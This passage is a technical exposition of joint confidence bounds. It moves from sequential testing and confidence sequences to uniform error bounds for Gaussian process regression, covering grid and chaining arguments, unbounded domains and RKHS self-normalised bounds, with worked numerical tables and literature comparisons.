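Suppose we take repeated readings at x, with independent noise of standard deviation R, and estimate f(x) by their average. After n readings, the 95% interval is the average ± 1.96R/√n. If S_n is the sum of the n errors, the interval misses f(x) whenever |S_n|/(R√n) exceeds 1.96. For any n fixed in advance, this has probability 0.05 if the noise is normal. At n = 1, 100, 10,000 and so on, successive values of S_n/(R√n) have a correlation of only 0.1, because each sample is a hundred times larger than the last and so consists almost entirely of new readings. Each of these sample sizes therefore gives a nearly independent 5% chance of a miss,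 and because the list is endless, the interval eventually misses f(x).

By the law of the iterated logarithm, with probability one,

lim sup S_n / (R √(2n log log n)) = 1,

so the peaks of S_n/(R√n) grow like √(2 log log n). Erdős (1942), in *On the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, credits the result for fair coin tosses to Khinchin and Kolmogorov, and it also holds for independent, identically distributed noise with finite variance. The quantity √(2 log log n) has no upper limit, although it grows extraordinarily slowly: it passes 1.96 at about n = 920 and 3 only at about n = 10³⁹.

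A limit theorem does not show how soon the problem becomes serious. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*, asked whether the chance of a false result becomes noticeably high only after a very large number of tests. The question also applies to confidence intervals, because a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a value exactly when the 95% interval excludes it. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces their figures for normal data. The last column below adds the probability if each test used entirely new data.

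| Tests, one after each observation | Probability of at least one false result | With independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.401 |
| 20 | 0.248 | 0.642 |
| 50 | 0.320 | 0.923 |
| 100 | 0.374 | 0.994 |

The error rate almost quadruples within ten tests. It then rises more slowly, because each new observation changes the average less and less.

When the number of tests is known, one can correct the threshold exactly. McPherson published a short table of such thresholds for doctors in 1974, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*. With ten tests, a level of 1.07% for each, or a multiplier of 2.55, keeps the overall error rate at 5%. A union bound allows only 0.5% per test, which requires a multiplier of 2.81. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*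 calls the standard adjustments for multiple tests too conservative here because the tests share data.

*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that online experiments with no limit on the number of tests can use a requirement that is arbitrarily close to constant.

Even with a correct prior, the 95% credible interval approaches the ordinary interval as more readings arrive, so in an endless run it almost surely misses f(x) at some point. A correct prior does give 95% coverage when someone uses the data to decide when to stop. To stop exactly when the interval misses, they would have to know f(x).

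### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals, one for each sample size, such that with probability at least 1 − δ they all contain the true value. It is the equivalent of joint calibration for a single unknown number. The idea goes back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed it for online experiments, where people watch the results continuously and stop when they like. They show that coverage at all times together is equivalent to coverage at every stopping time. For a fixed true value, the second implies the first because one possible rule is to stop at the first miss, and coverage under that rule means the probability of ever missing is at most δ.

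For independent readings whose errors are sub-Gaussian with constant 1, one of their confidence sequences is

average of n readings ± 1.7 √( (log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/δ)) / n ).

It contains log log n where the split δ/π_n leads to log n. To see why, take any λ > 0 and consider

L_n = exp(λS_n − λ²n/2).

By the sub-Gaussian condition, each new reading multiplies L_n by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1. Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and never rises on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Taking logarithms gives

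S_n < log(1/δ)/λ + λn/2 for all n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This is a straight line in n. At n = 2 log(1/δ)/λ² it equals √(2n log(1/δ)), which is what the tail bound ½ exp(−c²/2) would give for that sample size alone, without its factor ½. So at this point, extending the guarantee to all other times loosens the bound only by losing the factor ½. Far from this point the line is much too high. But if λ is chosen so that this point falls in the middle of a range from n to 2n, on a logarithmic scale, the line is only 1.5% too high at either end.

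Howard and colleagues therefore divide time into periods that double in length, use one line for each period and apply the union bound across the periods. Reading n falls in roughly period log₂ n. That period's share of δ shrinks as an inverse power of log n, and the logarithm of the share contributes only log log n to the width. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no valid confidence sequence can improve on this rate.

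They also describe a second construction, which averages L_n over many values of λ. The average still starts at 1 and never rises in expectation, so Ville's inequality applies again. If λ has a normal distribution, the result is

|S_n| < √( (n + ρ) log((n + ρ)/(δ²ρ)) ) for all n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where the user chooses ρ > 0 to decide at which sample sizes the bound is tightest.

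The table below gives each bound as a multiple of 1/√n, the standard deviation of the average when the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. As before, δ = 0.05.

| Readings n | Fixed 95% interval | Share δ/π_n for each n | Doubling periods | Average over λ, ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.64 | 3.17 | 8.18 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 4.02 | 3.78 | 3.66 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 5.04 | 3.99 | 3.04 |
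| 10,000 | 1.96 | 6.62 | 4.21 | 3.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.96 | 7.89 | 4.34 | 4.18 |

The fixed interval is the only one of the four that does not hold jointly. Doubling periods give a narrower interval than separate shares from the sixth reading onwards. Averaging over λ gives a width that grows like √(log n) and will eventually exceed the width from doubling periods, but it is narrower at every sample size in the table, from 10 to a million. Howard and colleagues recommend the formula with doubling periods only where a simple closed form is essential. Their finer numerical version of the averaging method gives intervals at most twice as wide as the fixed interval over five orders of magnitude in n.

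These confidence sequences bound the average of repeated readings of one quantity, whereas μ_n(x) combines readings from many inputs with unequal weights. If each of 1,000 inputs has its own average, a union bound can still combine the 1,000 sequences by giving each δ/1,000. With doubling periods, the multiplier is then 5.50 after 100 readings at every input and 5.67 after 10,000, compared with 6.26 and 7.59 for separate shares. Nearly all of the remaining widening comes from the number of inputs, which is infinite when x can vary continuously.

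## Continuity arguments that extend a grid to every input

When x can be any point in an interval or a cube, the union bound is useless because the probabilities of a miss at infinitely many inputs add up to infinity. Without further assumptions, no finite β_n is large enough. For example, if the errors at different inputs were independent, a miss would be certain at some input. A joint bound on a continuous domain therefore needs a limit on how much f can differ between nearby inputs.

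With such a limit, a finite grid is enough. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) prove a bound of this kind in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*. Like the lemma for finite sets, it assumes that f is a draw from the model's prior and that the noise is normal with the assumed variance. It also assumes that f has a Lipschitz constant L_f, which means that the values of f at any two inputs differ by at most L_f times the distance between them.

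### The derivation

Pick a distance τ and a finite set of grid points such that every input lies within τ of one of them. The smallest possible number of points is the covering number M(τ). For one dataset of n measurements, the union bound over these points shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x′) − μ_n(x′)| ≤ β(τ) σ_n(x′) at every grid point x′, where β(τ) = √(2 log(M(τ)/δ)).

Now take any input x and let x′ be its nearest grid point. By the triangle inequality,

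|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − μ_n(x′)| + |μ_n(x′) − μ_n(x)|.

The first term is at most L_f τ. If L_μ is a Lipschitz constant of μ_n, the last is at most L_μ τ. The middle term is at most β(τ) σ_n(x′), and σ_n(x′) exceeds σ_n(x) by at most ω(τ), the largest change in σ_n over a distance τ. Together,

|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ β(τ) σ_n(x) + γ(τ) for all x, where γ(τ) = (L_f + L_μ) τ + β(τ) ω(τ).

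This is the bound of Lederer and colleagues, a scaled σ_n plus a discretisation term γ. The step from the grid to all inputs is deterministic, so if L_f is known, the bound over all inputs still fails with probability at most δ. The grid is used only in the proof, so an algorithm that uses the bound needs only M(τ) and the three constants, without evaluating the model at the grid points.

### Counting the grid points

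For a cube of side r in d dimensions, cut each side into m equal parts and put a grid point at the centre of each of the m^d small cubes. The farthest points of a small cube are its corners, at a distance of r√d/(2m) from the centre. This is at most τ if m is at least r√d/(2τ). Rounding up to a whole number adds less than 1, so

M(τ) ≤ (1 + r√d/(2τ))^d.

Published versions differ slightly. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) leaves out the 1 that covers the rounding, and the 2019 paper has (1 + r/τ)^d. The cubic grid supports the 2019 version only up to four dimensions. From 13 dimensions that version is false for small τ, because the balls around so few points would have less total volume than the cube. The numerical effect is small, since only the logarithm of M(τ) matters. In six dimensions at τ = 0.001, the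 2019 version gives a factor of 9.4 instead of 9.6.

The table shows β(τ) for r = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Dimensions | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.001 | τ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 13.2 |

In one dimension, making the grid a thousand times finer raises the factor β(τ) from 4.3 to 5.7. In six dimensions, the same refinement multiplies the number of grid points by about 10¹⁸, but β(τ) rises only from 9.6 to 13.2. For small τ, β(τ) is roughly √(2d log(1/τ)), so it grows with the square root of the dimension d.

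### How fast the standard deviation can change

The 2019 paper bounds ω(τ) using L_k, the Lipschitz constant of the kernel:

ω(τ) ≤ √( 2τ L_k (1 + n ‖(K_n + λI)⁻¹‖ max k) ),

where ‖·‖ is the largest eigenvalue and max k the largest kernel value. This grows with the amount of data. Curi and colleagues needed a limit that does not, because the Lipschitz constant of σ_n enters their regret bound raised to the power of the number of steps in an episode. They prove that

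|σ_n(x) − σ_n(x′)| ≤ d_k(x, x′), where d_k(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)),

for every n and every dataset. The function d_k is called the kernel metric. It equals the prior standard deviation of the difference f(x) − f(x′), which gives a short alternative to their proof. Standard deviations obey a triangle inequality, so σ_n(x) is at most σ_n(x′) plus the posterior standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′). Data never increase that last quantity above its prior value, d_k(x, x′).

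For the squared-exponential kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), d_k(x, x′) is at most |x − x′|, so σ_n has Lipschitz constant 1 for any number of measurements. Curi and colleagues warn that a Lipschitz kernel doesn't always have a Lipschitz kernel metric. For example, the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) is Lipschitz, but for nearby inputs its metric is about √(2|x − x′|), which is much larger than |x − x′|.

The two limits on ω(τ) can differ greatly. In the earlier example with ten readings at x = 0 and noise variance 0.1, the 2019 formula limits the change in σ_n at τ = 0.001 to 0.35, while the kernel metric limits it to 0.001.

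### How fast the mean can change

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, μ_n(x) = k_n(x)ᵀα with α = (K_n + λI)⁻¹y_n. Moving x by a distance τ changes each of the n kernel values by at most L_k τ, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

L_μ ≤ L_k √n ‖α‖.

Everything on the right can be computed from the data. But the bound does not account for cancellation between the weights, and Lederer and colleagues show that it can grow in proportion to n. If the ten readings at x = 0 average 1 and scatter around it as much as the noise variance predicts, the bound is about 18, although the steepest slope of μ_n is 0.6. With 1,000 such readings, the bound is about 1,900 and the steepest slope is still 0.6.

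The kernel metric helps here too. If g is a draw from the prior, μ_n(x) is the covariance between g(x) and the weighted sum of the values of g at the measured inputs, with weights α. That sum has variance αᵀK_nα, so

|μ_n(x) − μ_n(x′)| ≤ √(αᵀK_nα) d_k(x, x′).

In the example, this gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.99, however scattered the readings are. In the worst case, it grows like √n rather than n.

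### How fast the true function can change

The kernel determines μ_n and σ_n, but L_f depends on the unknown function. An engineer may know a bound on L_f from physics, such as a simplified model of a motor. Otherwise the bound has to come from the prior, since a prior over functions is also a prior over their slopes.

Srinivas and colleagues express this as a condition on the kernel in their Theorem 2. For some constants a and b, and for each coordinate j, a draw f from the prior must satisfy

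P( sup_x |∂f/∂x_j| > L ) ≤ a exp(−(L/b)²) for every L > 0.

With probability at least 1 − δ_L, no partial derivative exceeds L = b√(log(da/δ_L)) anywhere, by a union bound over the d coordinates. The complete bound then fails with probability at most δ + δ_L. L grows slowly as δ_L shrinks, so δ_L can be very small.

Lederer and colleagues compute the slope limit L_f from the kernel. The derivative of a Gaussian process is another Gaussian process, so they bound its expected maximum and add a margin for how far the maximum can exceed its expectation. For the squared-exponential kernel on an interval of length 1, with δ_L = 0.01, their formula gives L_f ≈ 38, but a limit of about 3.0 would be enough by Rice's formula for level crossings. They report that the constant computed in their own simulation was 10 to 100 times too large.

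The 2021 article also uses these slope limits when fitting the kernel. The fit cannot choose a kernel whose computed limit is smaller than the slopes engineers expect. This excludes the worst kernels, but the test is weak because the limit is so loose. The article's formula gives the kernel above a limit of about 31, so that kernel would pass for a function known to have slopes of 10, even though under it slopes above 3 have a prior probability of only about 1%.

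### Kernels that break the slope condition

Srinivas and colleagues state that their condition holds for stationary kernels (those that depend only on x − x′) that are four times differentiable. These include the squared-exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with smoothness parameter ν above 2. The condition fails for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, exp(−|x − x′|), which is the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process prior with this kernel are continuous but almost nowhere differentiable, so they have no Lipschitz constant.

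A kernel with four derivatives satisfies the slope condition, but so do some kernels without them. The widely used Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 does not have four derivatives, but functions drawn from it have continuous derivatives. Those derivatives form a Gaussian process whose maximum has the required tail, so the slope condition still holds. The condition fails for Matérn kernels with ν of 1 or less.

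Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that no result like their regret theorem holds for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel. A joint confidence bound is still possible because the grid argument needs only continuity, not a Lipschitz constant. Over a short distance τ, a draw from this prior changes by an amount proportional to √τ, like a random walk. A rough calculation for an interval of length 1 shows that, with probability 0.95, a draw stays within 0.2 of its value at the nearest grid point across the whole interval when τ = 0.001, and within 0.01 when τ = 10⁻⁶. Rough functions therefore need a much finer grid, but this raises β(τ) only slightly.

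### Choosing the distance τ

A smaller τ reduces γ(τ) almost in proportion and increases β(τ) slowly. The table shows both for the example with ten readings at x = 0, on the interval from 0 to 1. It uses the kernel metric for μ_n and σ_n, and takes L_f = 38, so the total failure probability is 0.05 + 0.01. The last column gives the discretisation term computed with the 2019 formulas for L_μ and ω(τ).

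| τ | β(τ) | γ(τ) | Bound at x = 0 | Bound at x = 1 | γ(τ), 2019 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.72 | 0.43 | ±0.80 | ±3.39 | 4.7 |
| 0.001 | 4.29 | 0.04 | ±0.47 | ±3.47 | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 4.80 | 0.004 | ±0.48 | ±3.83 | 0.54 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.68 | 0.00004 | ±0.57 | ±4.53 | 0.06 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.44 | below 10⁻⁶ | ±0.64 | ±5.13 | 0.007 |

No single τ is best everywhere. Near the data σ_n is small, so γ matters more and a finer grid is better. Far from the data σ_n is large, so keeping β(τ) low is better. Lederer and colleagues made the same point in 2021 and suggested choosing τ small enough that γ is negligible.

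Poor constants widen the best bound surprisingly little. With the 2019 formulas, the discretisation term at τ = 0.001 is over 30 times larger than with the kernel metric. But the best bound at x = 0, with τ around 10⁻⁷, is ±0.63, only about a third wider than the ±0.46 possible with the kernel metric. This explains why Lederer and colleagues could use τ = 10⁻⁸ in their simulations and ignore the error in L_f. Their first example has two input dimensions, a domain 10 units wide and δ = 0.01, which gives a factor of about 9.5. For a simulated robot arm with four input dimensions, the factor is about 13. They describe the bounds in the first example as rather conservative.

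### Refining the grid as data accumulate

This result does not establish joint calibration because it covers only one dataset and γ(τ) is not a multiple of σ_n(x). Giving iteration n the share δ/π_n of the failure probability extends the result to the datasets at all iterations. Handling the γ(τ) term requires a finer grid as n grows.

If k(x, x) = 1, then σ_n(x) is never below √(λ/(n + λ)). So once τ_n is small enough for γ(τ_n) to be below √(λ/(n + λ)), the discretisation term is at most one σ_n(x), and

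|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ (β_n + 1) σ_n(x) for all x and all n, where β_n = √(2 log(M(τ_n) π_n/δ)).

With a squared-exponential kernel and the kernel-metric limits, a τ_n proportional to 1/n is fine enough. Then log M(τ_n) grows like d log n, and the scaling factor grows like √(2(d + 2) log n). This satisfies the original joint condition on a continuous domain for unlimited iterations. For a finite set of inputs, β_n grows like √(4 log n), so the continuous domain again increases the scaling factor by roughly the square root of the dimension.

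Srinivas and colleagues also refine the grid with n, but in a way that avoids limits on μ_n and σ_n altogether. They choose each grid so that f differs by at most 1/n² between any input and its nearest grid point [x]_n. Their confidence bound then compares f(x) with the model at the grid point:

|f(x) − μ_{n−1}([x]_n)| ≤ β_n σ_{n−1}([x]_n) + 1/n².

The regret proof needs this bound only at the unknown best input x*. The algorithm picks the input that maximizes μ + βσ over the whole domain, so μ + βσ is at least as high there as at the grid point [x*]_n, and the proof does not use the continuity of σ_n. The errors 1/n² sum to π²/6 over an unlimited run, so they add less than 2 to the total regret. The bound is less convenient for other purposes, because bounding f at a given x requires finding the grid point first.

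With their formula for β_n, the squared-exponential kernel on an interval of length 1 and δ = 0.05, the factor is 3.5 in the first iteration, 5.5 in the tenth, 7.0 in the hundredth and 9.3 in the 10,000th. For a fixed set of 1,000 inputs, it was 4.6, 5.5, 6.3 and 7.6 at the same iterations. The factor starts lower in the continuous problem because the first grid is coarse, and ends higher because the grid keeps growing.

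Lederer and colleagues set τ_n proportional to 1/n² to show when the error goes to zero at every input. They state that γ(τ_n) is of order 1/n, but under their own bound on ω, the term β(τ_n) ω(τ_n) falls only like √(log n/n). Their conclusion still holds because γ(τ_n) still goes to zero. The largest error over the domain also goes to zero if σ_n falls slightly faster than 1/√(log n) at every input.

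That condition is about data, and here the dimension costs far more than a square root. The 2021 article shows that, for kernels that decrease with distance, m readings within a distance ρ of x guarantee

σ_n²(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)² / (k(0) + λ/m),

where k(ρ) is the kernel value at distance ρ. In the running example, ten readings within 0.1 of x keep σ_n(x) below 0.15. On an interval of length 1, ten readings at each of five points achieve this everywhere. In a six-dimensional cube, the same cubic arrangement has 13⁶ points, or about 4.8 million, each with ten readings. A smooth kernel would in fact need fewer, because this formula ignores all readings beyond ρ. Still, refining a grid in a proof costs almost nothing, while filling a high-dimensional domain with measurements can be impossible.

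### Chaining

On a single grid, β(τ) keeps rising as τ shrinks, because the union bound ignores the correlation between neighbouring errors. For the squared-exponential prior on the interval from 0 to 1, before any data are observed, the union bound gives 4.3 standard deviations at τ = 0.001 and 6.4 at τ = 10⁻⁸. By Rice's formula, only about 2.25 are needed for probability 0.95 at any resolution.

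Chaining replaces the single grid with a sequence of grids, each finer than the last. Start with one point in the middle of the interval, then use the midpoints of its two halves, then of its four quarters, and so on. To reach an input x, follow the chain of midpoints x_0, x_1, x_2, … that approaches it and write

f(x) = f(x_0) + [f(x_1) − f(x_0)] + [f(x_2) − f(x_1)] + …

Each bracketed difference is a normal variable whose standard deviation is the kernel metric between consecutive points. Level i has 2^i possible brackets, each with a standard deviation of at most 2^−(i+1). If level i gets the share δ/2^(i+1) of the failure probability, the union bound requires a multiplier of √(2 log(2^(2i+1)/δ)) at that level. The multipliers grow like √i while the bounds on the standard deviations halve with each level, so the products have a finite sum. For δ = 0.05, the first point contributes 2.72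 and the next three levels contribute 0.80, 0.45 and 0.25. The total, including the first point and all levels, is about 4.5.

Chaining covers every input without a slope condition on f or a final grid. It works even for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck prior, where the standard deviations shrink only by a factor of √2 per level and the sum is about 12. But for the smooth prior, the sum of 4.5 is no better than the value from a well-chosen single grid, and both are about twice the true requirement. The advantage of chaining is that the sum doesn't grow when a finer resolution is needed.

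Lederer and colleagues use a standard form of this argument, due to Dudley, to bound the expected maximum of the derivatives of f. Its general-purpose constant of 12 is a major reason why their L_f is much larger than necessary. After measurements, the brackets should use posterior standard deviations, which are smaller. The resulting bound combines several standard deviations and is not a multiple of σ_n(x), so it doesn't fit directly into algorithms that take a single β_n. In *Stochastic Process Bandits*, Contal and Vayatis (2016) therefore designed a bandit algorithm around chaining. The algorithm builds a tree of successively finer discretisations and computes its upper confidence bounds from that tree.

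### Unbounded domains

Every argument so far assumes a bounded domain, because an unbounded one has no finite covering number. However, Gaussian noise can push a controlled system to any state. The solution is to show that the system stays inside some ball with high probability, and then to cover that ball.

Consider a system with a state of p components that runs for H steps per episode, with next state f(s, a) + ω. Suppose that each component of ω is sub-Gaussian with constant R. There are pH noise values in episode n, so by the tail bound and the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of them ever exceeds

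c_n = R √(2 log(2pH π_n/δ))

in any episode n. The noise vector then has length at most √p c_n. If f changes by at most L_f per unit of distance between states, and no action moves the system farther than F from the origin in one step without noise, the next state satisfies

‖s_{h+1}‖ ≤ L_f ‖s_h‖ + F + √p c_n.

Applying this H times from a starting state s_0 shows that all states in episode n stay in a ball of radius

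b_n = max(1, L_f^H) ‖s_0‖ + (F + √p c_n)(1 + L_f + … + L_f^(H−1)).

The radius depends on n only through c_n, so it grows like √(log n). It can grow much faster with the number of steps. Take p = 4, H = 100, R = 0.01, F = 0.1, s_0 = 0 and δ = 0.05. If L_f = 0.9, the radius is 1.9 in the first episode and 2.4 in the thousandth. If L_f = 1.1, it is about 26,000 in the first episode and 33,000 in the thousandth.

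Even such a huge ball has only a moderate effect on the scaling factor. With one action as a fifth input, a single episode and τ = 0.001, raising L_f from 0.9 to 1.1 increases β(τ) from 9.5 to 13.6. The noise limit, the slope limit on f and the grid bounds each get a third of the failure probability. The radius b_n does not depend on the run, so the grid bounds can hold on the whole ball without conditioning on where the system went. The final guarantee covers only the inputs inside each episode's ball, so a planner that simulates trajectories has to keep them inside it.

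If f is a draw from a stationary prior, it has no finite Lipschitz constant over an infinite domain, because somewhere it is arbitrarily steep. Limiting the slope only within the ball is circular, because the limit depends on the ball's radius, which depends on the limit. One way to avoid this is to bound the values of f instead of its slopes. For instance, the earlier squared-exponential draw stays within ±2.9 on an interval of length 10 with probability 0.95. If it does, and the state is a single number that starts between −5 and 5, the state can't leave this range until the noise exceeds 2.1. This doesn't work if the model predicts the change in the state, because the changes can add up.

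On unbounded domains, Curi and colleagues use a ball to bound how much uncertainty the model can encounter during learning, a quantity that enters their regret bound. They don't need the ball for calibration, because they assume a limit on the complexity of f that makes their confidence bounds hold everywhere. Their radius is of order L_f^H H p log(Hn²), which depends more strongly on p and n than b_n does but has the same exponential factor. For the squared-exponential kernel, they report that moving to an unbounded domain increases the regret bound only by a power of a logarithm.

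## Bounds for a fixed function of limited complexity

The union bound and the grid argument both relied on f being a draw from the model's prior. In the frequentist setting, f is fixed and unknown, and we assume only that its complexity, measured by a norm that the kernel defines, is at most some number B. The bound for this setting uses the same μ_n and σ_n, and its proof needs neither a grid nor a union bound.

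### The RKHS norm

Each point z defines a function k(·, z). For the squared-exponential kernel of the earlier examples, it is a bump of height 1 centred at z. A weighted sum of bumps,

g(x) = a_1 k(x, z_1) + … + a_m k(x, z_m),

has the squared norm

‖g‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j).

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel consists of all such sums and their limits.

Functions that change quickly have a large norm. Suppose g equals 1 at one input and −1 at another. If κ is the kernel value between the two inputs, the norm of g is at least √(2/(1 − κ)). This lower bound is 1.42 for inputs a distance of 3 apart, 2.25 for a distance of 1 and 20 for a distance of 0.1. The norm depends on the kernel. Under the linear kernel xx′, the space contains only the functions wx, with norm |w|.

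The norm comes from an inner product ⟨g, h⟩ with the reproducing property, g(x) = ⟨g, k(x, ·)⟩ for every g in the space. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two norms, so if ‖f‖ ≤ B,

|f(x)| ≤ B √k(x, x) and |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B d_k(x, x′),

where d_k is the kernel metric from the grid argument. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, use the second inequality to explain why the norm measures smoothness. With B = 3 and the squared-exponential kernel, f stays between −3 and 3 and its slope never exceeds 3.

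Draws from the prior are too rough to belong to this space because their norm is infinite. For a draw observed exactly at n distinct inputs, the smallest squared norm of any function through the observed values is n on average. This smallest norm is therefore around 32 for 1,000 inputs and grows without limit as inputs are added.

### Splitting the error

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the readings, μ_n(x) = Σ h_i(x) y_i, where the weights h_i(x) are the entries of h_n(x) = (K_n + λI)⁻¹ k_n(x). Since y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i,

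f(x) − μ_n(x) = [ f(x) − Σ h_i(x) f(x_i) ] − Σ h_i(x) ε_i.

The bracket is the error that would remain without noise. By the reproducing property, it is the inner product of f with the function k(x, ·) − Σ h_i(x) k(x_i, ·), so it is at most B times the norm of that function. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, multiply out the norm and get

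|f(x) − Σ h_i(x) f(x_i)| ≤ B σ̃_n(x), where σ̃_n²(x) = σ_n²(x) − λ‖h_n(x)‖²

and ‖h_n(x)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Most papers replace σ̃_n by the larger σ_n.

If f were drawn from the prior, σ̃_n(x) would be the standard deviation of the bracket. Here it is the largest error that a function of norm 1 can cause at x, which is why σ_n remains useful when f is not random.

This step is nearly sharp in the one-measurement example, where the 95% credible interval at x = 1 missed f(1) in about 99% of repetitions for a function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 2. Such a function has a norm of at least 2.52. For B = 2.52, the bracket is at most 2.52 × 0.80 = 2.01, and the actual bias was 2.

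### One random number for all inputs

The noise part, Σ h_i(x) ε_i, is the function that the formula for μ_n would return if the readings were pure noise. To bound it, note that every function g in the RKHS satisfies

|g(x)| ≤ (σ_n(x)/√λ) √( λ‖g‖² + Σ g(x_i)² ).

In words, a function with a small norm and small values at the measured inputs must be small everywhere, in proportion to σ_n(x). This is Cauchy–Schwarz again, for a modified inner product that multiplies ⟨g, h⟩ by λ and adds the products g(x_i)h(x_i). When g is the noise part, the second square root becomes

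Q_n = √( εᵀ K_n (K_n + λI)⁻¹ ε ),

where ε is the column of the n noise values. Q_n does not contain x. A limit on this one random number therefore bounds the noise part at every input together, in the same way that a limit on eᵀΣ⁻¹e bounded the error of a fitted straight line everywhere.

### All iterations through Ville's inequality

It remains to bound Q_n for all n at once. Pick any function g and define

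L_n(g) = exp( Σ [ g(x_i) ε_i/R − g(x_i)²/2 ] ), with the sum over i = 1, …, n.

The algorithm chooses x_i before the noise ε_i occurs, so g(x_i) is a fixed number by then. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R given the past, L_n(g) is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, as in the derivation of confidence sequences. This means that its expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value.

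Now average L_n(g) over functions g drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel k/λ. The average is still a supermartingale that starts at 1, and working out the normal integral gives

M_n = det(I + K_n/λ)^(−1/2) exp( Q_n²/(2R²) ).

The Gaussian process serves only as a device for averaging, and nobody assumes that f comes from it. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M_n ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Taking logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ,

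Q_n² ≤ R² ( log det(I + K_n/λ) + 2 log(1/δ) ) for all n.

Such inequalities are called self-normalised because they measure the accumulated noise against a quantity that grows with the same data. If all readings are at one input, the inequality reduces to the confidence sequence that Howard and colleagues obtain by averaging with a normal distribution, with λ in place of their ρ.

An infinite-dimensional function space complicates the averaging step. Chowdhury and Gopalan handled it with a double average, over functions and over sequences of real numbers. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) gave a simpler argument in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*. They keep the first N functions of a basis, apply the known finite-dimensional result and let N grow.

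### The bound

Putting the two parts together, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ β_n σ_n(x) for all x and all n, where

β_n = B + (R/√λ) √( log det(I + K_n/λ) + 2 log(1/δ) ).

This is full joint calibration for one fixed function. Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems* (2013), contains a result of this form. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, later researchers on kernel bandits largely overlooked it, and others independently rediscovered weaker versions.

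The domain may be infinite and even unbounded. If f has p components, assigning δ/p to each changes log(1/δ) to log(p/δ). As in the bound of Fiedler and colleagues, λ need not match the real noise. The designer must fix λ before the run, however, because the proof uses the same average over g at every iteration. The designer must also know B and R, and an error in either can invalidate the guarantee.

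### Information gain

The term log det(I + K_n/λ) measures how much the readings could reveal about f. Half of it equals a sum with one term for each reading,

½ log det(I + K_n/λ) = Σ ½ log( 1 + σ²_{i−1}(x_i)/λ ).

A reading adds a lot if the model was uncertain at that input and little if it was not. In the running example, with λ = 0.1, the first reading at x = 0 adds 1.20 and the tenth adds only 0.05. The maximum information gain γ_n is the largest value that the sum can take for any choice of n inputs. Under the Gaussian model, it is the largest possible mutual information between n readings and f, in natural-log units. Replacing the log determinant by 2γ_n gives a scaling factor that does not depend on where the readings were:

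β_n = B + (R/√λ) √( 2γ_n + 2 log(1/δ) ).

Take ten readings at x = 0, a noise constant of R = √0.1 ≈ 0.32, δ = 0.05 and B = 3. The log determinant is log(1 + 10/0.1) = 4.62 and 2 log(1/δ) is 5.99. Since R/√λ = 1,

β_10 = 3 + √(4.62 + 5.99) = 3 + 3.26 = 6.26.

With σ_10(0) = 0.10, the bound at x = 0 is ±0.62. If all further readings are also taken at x = 0, the factor rises to 6.6 after 100 readings and 7.2 after 10,000. For inputs anywhere between 0 and 1, γ_10 is about 3.8, so the version of the bound that covers every choice of inputs has β_10 ≈ 6.7.

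How fast γ_n grows depends on the kernel and the dimension d. On a bounded domain, it grows no faster than (log n)^(d+1) for the squared-exponential kernel and, apart from logarithmic factors, no faster than n^(d/(2ν+d)) for a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν. On an unbounded domain, readings can lie so far apart that none helps to predict another. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) points out that γ_n is then usually proportional to n. With λ = 0.1, each reading can add as much as 1.20 to γ_n, and β_n grows like √n, the same rate as the trivial factor that made bounds useless. Using the log determinant of the actual readings instead of γ_n avoids this as long as the system stays in a limited region.

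Published constants differ widely. In their theorem for functions of bounded norm, Srinivas and colleagues use

β_n = √( 2B² + 300 γ_{n−1} log³(n/δ) )

and assume that the noise never exceeds a known limit, whose square is λ. If the noise in the example never exceeds 0.32, their factor at n = 10 is about 406. Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced it with

β_n = B + R √( 2(γ_{n−1} + 1 + log(1/δ)) ),

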